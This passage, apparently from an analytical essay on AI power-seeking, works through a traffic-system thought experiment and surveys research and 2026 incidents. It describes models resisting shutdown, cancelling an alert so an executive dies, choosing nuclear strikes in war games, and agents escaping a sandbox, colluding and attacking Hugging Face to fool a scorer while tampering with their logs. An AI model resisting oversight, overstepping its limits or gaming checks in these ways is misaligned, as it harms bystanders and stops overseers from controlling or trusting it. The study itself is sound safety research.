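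The system might also do better by waiting. Suppose its chance of resisting successfully is 30% for the first five years and 90% after that, perhaps because the city has come to rely on it. If it cooperates for five years, it can expect to save about 205 lives. It then has a 59% chance of still being in operation, and successful resistance at that point would let it run for another 15 years and save 750 more lives. The whole plan would save an expected 205 + 0.59 × 0.9 × 750, or about 603 lives, which is more than either immediate resistance or permanent cooperation would save. Five years of good behaviour would then be part of the plan, which is one reason good behaviour during testing is hard to interpret.

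Punishing the system whenever people see it seeking power might not stop it from doing so. The 2022 paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that because power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn rewards, such training could reward power-seeking that is discreet or unmonitored.

### The few people who hold the switch

So far the calculation has ignored anyone who might get hurt when the system resists, and a system that counts only road deaths will ignore them too. A system that counts every death equally would never kill all the residents, because that would kill far more people than it could save. But if it were certain to succeed, it could kill up to 560 people to stay in operation and still reduce the total number of deaths. Perhaps only ten engineers can reach the switch, so counting every death equally wouldn't protect them.

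Clark makes a similar point about machines whose goal is human welfare. The people who can overrule such a machine are a small fraction of the people whose welfare it counts, so harming them hardly affects the total. He doesn't expect the machine to kill them, though, because it may have easier ways to keep running, such as complying, making itself indispensable, or influencing them so that they never use their power. Even the Go program that Müller and Cannon imagined might use bribery rather than murder. Their list of ideas, which Häggström says believers in instrumental convergence would happily suggest, includes robbing a bank and paying the opponent to lose.

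A strict ban on killing would protect the engineers' lives, and a penalty for side effects might discourage the system from damaging the city. Neither would necessarily stop the system from persuading the engineers that switching it off was too dangerous.

The result changes if the system cares how many lives are saved, no matter who saves them. If the engineers want to replace it with a newer system that saves 60 lives a year instead of 50, shutdown saves 10 more lives a year and the system has no reason to resist. It also has no reason to resist if it expects the engineers to switch it off only when it is making a mistake. Clark limits his argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction.

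### Short tasks

The value of preventing shutdown also depends on how long the system's job lasts. If the yearly risk of shutdown is 10%, a system that only has to time the traffic lights for one day faces a risk of about 0.03%. Resistance would be worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 99.97% of the time, and extra power would be useless to the system once the day was over.

This supports the engineer Eric Drexler's view that highly capable AI doesn't have to consist of agents with long-term plans. According to Everitt and colleagues, he argues that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research and development until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, though no part of it was an agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes his Comprehensive AI Services model as a reason to think that advanced AI need not seek power by default, but adds that there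 may be pressures for it to do so.

Everitt and colleagues report two replies. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern worry that it will be too tempting to give tools more general abilities, especially if several organisations are competing. A collection of specialised tools might also behave like an agent, even if no single tool would.

The council would certainly be tempted this way, because it wants safe roads for decades. It could order 7,300 separate one-day jobs over 20 years, which would be much safer as long as each job's objective ended at midnight. If the council instead rewarded the system for the ten-year trend in deaths, the system would again have a reason to keep itself running into the next year.

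### Random goals and real ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. Each way the world might go gets a random value, independent of the others. For any two courses of action, these desires are equally likely to favour either one. Gallow therefore thinks nobody should give better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival.

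He does find that an agent with random desires is more likely to make some kinds of choice than others. One bias is towards choices that leave less to chance. The value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be near the middle. The value of a guaranteed outcome is more often extreme, so it is more likely to be the best option. The other biases are towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that leave more choices for later. But he finds no such bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

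Tarsney defends part of the original idea. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it allows everything the other does and more. Survival seems to be such an option when the alternative is being switched off, because an agent that survives can still do nothing. The argument relies on treating a world where the agent sits idle as equivalent to one where it is off, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation.

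He also proves that we can't always predict an agent's choice from which option gives it more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that considers nine outcomes perfect and one worthless does better by ruling out the bad one, with an expected value of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values only one outcome does better by making it more likely, with an expected value of 1/4 instead of 1/9. So no ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices. But almost any goal would make near-absolute power attractive, so instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a realistic chance of getting it. A traffic system in a city with police, courts and an independent electricity company probably doesn't have that chance.

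Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that machines would pursue power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity.

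He doesn't think Turner and colleagues' theorem shows this. Resistance to shutdown makes a machine with catastrophic goals harder to stop, but it doesn't show that a machine would have such goals. He also describes a variation that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either engineers can remove the danger by offering machines a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what a machine will do.

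This is a strong objection to counting states, since the count depends on how finely you divide the world. It doesn't affect Tarsney's argument about survival, which compares what the options include, not how many states they contain.

Thorstad's last objection is that goals aren't assigned at random. If his values were shuffled, he might rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but it isn't luck that he wants to help her. Likewise, he argues, training gives machines some goals much more often than others. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

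Gallow and Thorstad give good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. The shutdown calculation doesn't depend on the theorem, because it starts from a particular goal that requires the system to run for 20 years. As Clark says in reply to Gallow, being switched off early makes any such goal harder to achieve, regardless of what a system with random desires would prefer. But Thorstad's bank example still applies. The system would resist only if its objective gave too little weight to the things that resistance would damage, and we can't tell from a calculation whether training would produce such an objective.

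### The drone that killed its operator

The most widely repeated example of a machine killing a person who was in its way never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, while a human operator had the final say over each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for refusing a strike. After it was trained with a penalty for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to stop it.

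News outlets reported the story as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

The story follows the same logic as the shutdown calculation, because the operator's refusals lower the drone's score. But Hamilton was illustrating the argument, so citing his story as evidence counts the argument twice. If the simulation had been real, other researchers could have examined the reward and the training record. They could also have checked whether the simulator included an operator the drone could attack, and whether the drone had ever tried to attack one by chance during training.

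## What language models choose when a harmful option is available

Nobody ran the drone simulation, but several researchers have put language models in situations where one available action would kill people. Heylighen predicts that the models won't choose that action. He argues that a language model writes by continuing the text plausibly, so every step in its plan has to be plausible as well as useful.

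His example is the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model will almost certainly not continue it with "a type of motor sport", because it has learned from writers who usually write what their readers find morally acceptable. He thinks later training on people's ratings strengthens this tendency.

Heylighen allows for one kind of lapse. A model trying to help a user who is about to lose his job might look for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. Heylighen expects training against obvious wrongdoing to prevent this. But the example also reveals a weakness in his argument, because a plausible step can be unethical. Blackmailing a boss is a more familiar plot than making paperclips out of people. Human writing also includes crime novels, war memoirs and books on nuclear strategy, where a reader may expect a killing to come next.

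### A function for starting a nuclear war

In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes trying to get GPT-4 "to kill us all". Users can define functions for GPT-4, which are commands it can choose to call. Ng defined one for starting a global thermonuclear war, though it wasn't connected to any real weapons. He then told GPT-4 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are their biggest cause, which is almost exactly Russell's story of the climate machine. Ng tried many versions of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

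Ng supplied both the idea and the means, so the test measured only whether GPT-4 would carry out the plan, not whether it would have thought of it by itself. GPT-4 didn't carry it out, which counts against the view that every capable system will take the shortest route to its stated goal.

Ng concludes that the chance of an AI wiping out humanity by accident, while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal, seems "vanishingly small", but his test can't show that. He doesn't say how many attempts he made. If he made 30 independent ones, the usual 95% confidence limit on how often GPT-4 would call the function would still be almost 10%. Even 3,000 attempts would only lower the limit to about 0.1%. A chatbot with a nuclear button also looks very much like a test, and a model that avoids the button may be less careful with ordinary-looking tools.

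Ng gives two explanations for his result. He says models are smart enough to know they should obey the law and avoid harm, which is close to the argument from absurdity. He also says training on human feedback has made models safer. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare a model that has had this training with one that hasn't.

### GPT-4 with and without training on human preferences

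*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in a set of war games. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy wrote private reasoning and chose from a list of 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. In the prompts, the researchers told the copies that these choices would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

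Each of the five models played ten games that began with no conflict, ten after an invasion, and ten after a cyberattack.

| Model | Nuclear actions, no conflict at the start | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |

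The percentages are shares of all the actions a model took. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the games that began peacefully, it took about 20 nuclear actions per game, while the trained GPT-4 took none. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4-Base could handle less text and was given only a summary of the consequences of earlier actions, not the list of actions. Rivera and colleagues found that several changes to the prompts made no significant difference.

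This result is a problem for Heylighen's argument, because GPT-4-Base is the purest text predictor of the five models. If the values in human writing were enough to filter out mass killing, GPT-4-Base should not have chosen nuclear attacks. Its choices may have been more careless than warlike. A random pick from the list would be a given action about 4% of the time, and one of the model's justifications for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." But even if the model chose a nuclear attack carelessly, the filter still failed.

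GPT-3.5's reasons sound more like strategy. Playing a country whose rival had acquired nuclear weapons, it planned a full nuclear attack to remove the threat and establish dominance in the region. Rivera and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that models may have learned to escalate from international relations scholars, who seem to write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate. If so, the planned attack was a plausible continuation of the kind Heylighen describes.

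### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

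At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more extreme than it was. Payne included an accident rule that occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. According to his main text, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war, though some of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself. The table counts these accidents, so some of the tactical strikes may have been accidental too.

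Accidents don't explain why the models never made concessions. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest action any model chose was returning to its starting position, which made up about 7% of the choices.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change. He suspects that training on human preferences gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that fails when defeat looks certain, but he can't check this without access to OpenAI's training records. If he is right, a council that tested a system by telling it to make the roads safer, with no deadline, would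 learn little about what the system would do if told to reach zero deaths by December.

In these games, however, the models were playing characters. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some included a line saying that the present opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted this line when it decided to threaten a strategic strike. A model may have written what an aggressive leader in a thriller would do. The games show which of the listed actions a model chooses in that role, but not whether it would choose the same action with real weapons.

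### Why another study found so little nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found models far less willing to use nuclear weapons. The researchers asked eight models for advice in 151 situations written by experts on international relations. Half of the situations were crises in which a nuclear-armed country, such as France or Pakistan, had to decide how far to escalate. The model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers across all 151 situations.

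Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Some of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because this study counted answers and Payne counted games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. The chance per choice would have to be about 9% for 95% of games to include a strike, so the difference in counting doesn't explain the whole gap. Payne's models also had to play a leader trying to win a game against a rival who kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues' models gave a single piece of advice and never saw the result.

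A city that uses a language model as an adviser is closer to the case Jensen and colleagues studied. If it lets the model run the roads day to day, Payne's games are the better comparison, because small chances add up and each decision changes the next situation.

Jensen and colleagues' results also show why a few runs aren't enough. They asked a model each question about a crisis five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne had 21 games for seven scenarios, about three each, so his figures for any one scenario could easily have come out differently.

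Adding two sentences raised the rate of nuclear threats and strikes in three of the eight models. One sentence said that the country's survival was at stake, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and a model called GLM. The added sentences had no significant effect on the other five models.

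Jensen and colleagues ran a small follow-up that comes closer than the other tests to showing what models propose on their own. They repeated some questions from all their situations with an extra option, "None of the above", and asked models that chose it what they would recommend instead. Out of 136 answers, 40 proposed something new, and only one of those included anything nuclear. The models mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure. This supports Heylighen, at least for models with preference training, which often choose a nuclear threat from a list but seldom bring up nuclear weapons when they write their own plan.

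### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments in which the person at risk was an obstacle to the model rather than an enemy to beat, as in the war games. In the most extreme experiment, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, an executive in charge of shutting the model down is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him. An automatic alert goes out to the emergency services, and the model has a tool that can cancel it. Most of the models Anthropic tested cancelled the alert.

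The executive's death removes someone who could stop the model, much as the road-safety system in the shutdown calculation might remove the engineers who can reach its switch. The death isn't part of the model's task, and the company clearly didn't want it. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, models responded to a perceived threat by leaking confidential information.

Willison calls the scenario with the executive "particularly contrived", which seems right, since office software rarely controls whether someone lives or dies. The scenario also reads like a story in which a character can let a trapped rival die, so a model might choose that outcome because it is a plausible way to continue the text. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often a working system would let someone die. But Ng's test was contrived too, so people who reject Anthropic's result for that reason can't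 rely on his.

The two tests also involved different harms. Ng's function would have killed everyone, including the user, while the models in Anthropic's test only had to cancel an alert to stop help from reaching one man. Unlike those models, GPT-4 had no reason to expect that anyone would replace it. A model could therefore avoid starting a nuclear war for the sake of the climate and still cancel the alert.

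### When the reasoning mentions the harm

The models' written reasoning is some evidence against the argument from absurdity, which holds that a system would do such things only if it had failed to understand them. In Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, Anthropic's researchers say the models "acknowledged the ethical constraints and yet still went ahead with harmful actions". The remark covers several of the scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning mentioned the executive's death.

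In the game between two copies of Claude, Payne reports, one copy described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" in which any further step could be catastrophic. It then started a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would show rivals around the world that pressure works. On the next turn, one of the two copies wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but still threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 insisted that its nuclear strikes would avoid population centres, so it very likely had some idea of why population centres matter.

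Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches its choice. Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models make up plausible explanations of their own behaviour, as people often do. But Payne's models had to write their assessment before they chose an action, so the warning was already in the text when they chose. According to Heylighen, everything written so far influences what comes next, but here the warning wasn't enough to change the choice.

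Defenders of the argument from absurdity could reply that the models understood the situation, including that nobody would really die, and that the experiments would therefore show a sensible attitude to fiction. This may be true of many of Payne's games, which had imaginary countries and rules for winning. It is harder to argue for Rivera and colleagues' games, because the prompts described the consequences as real, although a model might not have treated that description as true.

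Even on this reading, the danger remains, because safety would depend on the model correctly telling fiction from reality. An agent that manages a city's traffic sees the city only as text and numbers, so a real emergency might look very much like a test. Fox 5 NY rightly adds that it is unclear whether the models would behave the same way outside a simulation, which is equally true of models that behaved well in one.

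If choices in a simulation count, the experiments refute the claim that a system that can describe a harm will avoid it. They don't show that the models had a stable goal of harming anyone. The same model often answered the same question differently a moment later, which is hard to reconcile with the thought experiments, where a machine relentlessly pursues a single goal.

### What training on success changes

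Heylighen's argument is about systems that imitate human writing, but developers now also train models to succeed at tasks. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Salib and Goldstein explain that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, start out as ordinary language models. In a second phase, the models work through hard problems in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This training strengthens the long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, whether or not a person would have written them.

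Salib and Goldstein compare it with the training of AlphaZero, whose strategies people sometimes can't understand. They worry that as developers rely more on rewards for success, models may drift away from the broadly human-like goals they learned by imitation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a drift could happen. Suppose a model facing a very hard task uses a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 attempts. The shortcut always earns the reward, honest methods always fail, and each round of training doubles the odds of the shortcut. The model would use the shortcut in about 9% of its attempts after 10 rounds, 62% after 14, and 99% after 20.

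The calculation also supports part of Heylighen's argument. As with the merging cars, training can strengthen only what a model has tried. If the probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material is zero, doubling it any number of times leaves it at zero. A probability of one in 10³⁰ would be no different in practice, because the idea would never come up during training. His argument therefore holds up well for ideas that are alien to human writing, but not for harms that people often write about, such as blackmail, lying or threatening an enemy, because a model will sometimes try them.

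Training can also make harmful shortcuts more common only if some of the tasks include one that works and the reward doesn't penalise it. Geometry problems give a model no chance to harm anyone, unlike the test in which it could leave an executive in a server room. Salib and Goldstein offer an argument, but no measurements, about whether a model that learns to find any route to a correct proof also becomes more willing to do whatever gets it past a person in its way. Developers can reward restraint too. In Rivera and colleagues' games, about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear attacks, while GPT-4 with preference training never launched one.

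In the traffic example, a language model will readily suggest closing roads, because transport planners often write about it. Rewarding the model for a lower death count in a simulated city could then strengthen its tendency to close more roads, and every step would still read like ordinary transport policy. People who write about road safety hardly ever mention killing the residents, except in thought experiments like this one.

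## Harmful excess by AI agents in real and test systems

In the war games and the server-room story, researchers supplied the harmful option and tested whether a model would take it. During 2026, AI agents (language models that can run programs and take many steps on their own) went far beyond narrow tasks in ways nobody had given them as options, and several of the organisations they attacked were real.

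### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

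Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents given an impossible task seldom gave up, and some looked for a way out of the sandbox.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did next. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared server, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Although no human had asked for an attack, about 700 joined one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

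Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs.

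### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR gives a slightly different account. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

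METR's investigators used an AI to sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
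| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, assigned the labels, and METR can't rule out that it lied in some of its analysis.

The agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's scorer didn't assess their methods, so any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the supposed check, and broke into another company in the process. Often they had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. They were nothing like the ideal optimiser in the theorems, so a system can evidently do serious harm for a narrow goal even when it pursues that goal rather badly.

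Two-thirds of the agents wanted credentials or infrastructure, which fits Omohundro's prediction about gathering resources. The evidence fits his prediction about resisting shutdown less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably crash their own runs or ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One had much of its budget left but believed the scorer would fail it anyway. It reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so a sacrifice was rational. This fits the shutdown calculation, in which continuing to run is worth only as much as the system still expects to achieve.

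### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

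Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

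Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

In September AISI reported on fully simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that lacked the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

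### Faulty tests and mistaken beliefs

Poor test design explains much of this behavior. The agents at OpenAI could reach a vulnerable server, and AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. The impossible tasks also gave OpenAI's agents a motive. Only 22% of the tasks in the test were impossible, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

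However, an agent given an impossible task can also report that the task is impossible. Organisations will give AI systems impossible tasks outside tests too, and "end all road deaths" may be one of them. The council would want the system to report that the last few deaths can't be prevented at a price the council would accept, rather than look for a way into the hospital's computers.

Another possible excuse is that the agents thought everything was part of the exercise. Cybersecurity tests often use imitation companies, and an agent might mistake a real website for one. This could apply to AISI's agents, whose targets AISI described as "in practice, real people and organisations". Astra's targets were imitations, so its attacks might be weak evidence of what it would do to a real company.

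The excuse fits the Hugging Face agents much less well. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another called what it had found a "massive real HF security breach artifact". METR reviewed a sample of the agents' reasoning and found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

### Limits the agents understood

When the news broke, it was reasonable to think that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their work cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

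The agents' written reasoning, which METR described a month later, shows that many of them knew the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Of all the agents METR studied, between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

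The agents' actions also match their written reasoning. About 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% managed it in small tests. They had no reason to hide how they got the flag unless they knew they weren't supposed to get it that way. They aimed the deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer. METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people, although its investigators admit their search could have missed it.

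The argument from absurdity depends on systems respecting the limits they understand, and these agents mostly didn't. Its defenders can correctly say that breaking into a company is a much less absurd mistake than killing a city's population, but they can't rely on understanding alone to prevent either.

AISI's case is less clear. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. An agent might reasonably be unsure whether it could download a tool or search for a solution. It is less likely that a system able to invent several people to pressure a stranger needed a rule against doing so.

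### Training that rewarded the behaviour

The agents' training best explains why they ignored the limits. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had sometimes rewarded the same kind of conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and also succeeded.

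This kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The increase seems similar to the one in the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers and assumed that training doubles the odds of a harmful shortcut at every round.

OpenAI had also trained this model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR estimates that it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, with GPT-5.6 Sol making up the rest. The two models are of comparable size, so size alone can't explain the difference, but OpenAI may have started many more agents with one model than with the other. METR's investigation didn't cover training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own account.

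OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and encouragement from other agents all at once. All three probably contributed. But Anthropic and AISI also had incidents in the same few months, and no one has reported that those involved all three factors, so agents that exceed their task seem less unusual than "outlier" suggests. One of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

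### Wrong goals and random errors

A machine that closes every road each time anyone asks it for advice has a problem with its goal. If it closes a different road each time for no apparent reason, it is just unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure how much of AI failure is of each kind. They start from a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the system always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

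Suppose the right speed limit for a street is 30 km/h, and three imaginary systems each answer the question many times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 or 50, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 30 or 50, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The systems in the first two rows have the same total error, but only the one that always answers 50 behaves as if its goal were faster traffic.

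Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They usually asked each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

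Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

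Some researchers conclude that very capable AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, thought experiments about a machine that relentlessly pursues one goal are a poor guide to how real systems will fail.

But they believe that the tasks they used had no serious fault in the objective. They worry that a faulty objective will cause most of the remaining errors as models improve, because other kinds of error will shrink towards zero. ExploitGym and the instruction to minimise road deaths both had faulty objectives. In ExploitGym, a model could pass the test without doing the task.

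The Hugging Face attack had features of both kinds of failure. The agents were confused about how they would be scored and often about what they were looking for, yet 97 out of 100 were interested in the same thing. Working as a group may have made their individual errors less important. In the speed-limit example, averaging ten answers from the system that says 30 or 50 cuts the variance from 100 to 10 but leaves the squared bias at 100. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini. They consider averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because actions often can't be undone. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked in parallel and copied whatever succeeded, without averaging anything, so a crash or a silly idea in one run did little to hold back the rest.

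### Whether more capable systems go further

The same formula can be applied to AISI's simulated attacks, although AISI didn't do this. Count a run as 1 if the model attacks something outside its task and 0 if it doesn't, so that 0 is the right answer. If the attack rate is p, the total error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p × (1 − p). Error-incoherence is then 1 − p, which is about 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 71% for Astra. By this measure both models' attacks were mostly random, but those of the more capable model were less so. (The calculation treats all runs as repeated attempts at the same task.)

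A mostly random failure can still be nearly certain to happen over enough runs. If the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 73% chance of attacking something out of bounds at least once in 20 runs, and Astra would have a 99.9% chance.

Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but the two models also differ in their training. AISI's July figures don't settle the question either, since 17 actions by one model and two by another are hard to compare without the number of runs each model had. METR had already described cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, in its post on the length of tasks the model could complete, and it didn't consider the resulting figures robust. So the cheating wasn't limited to ExploitGym, but this doesn't show a trend across models.

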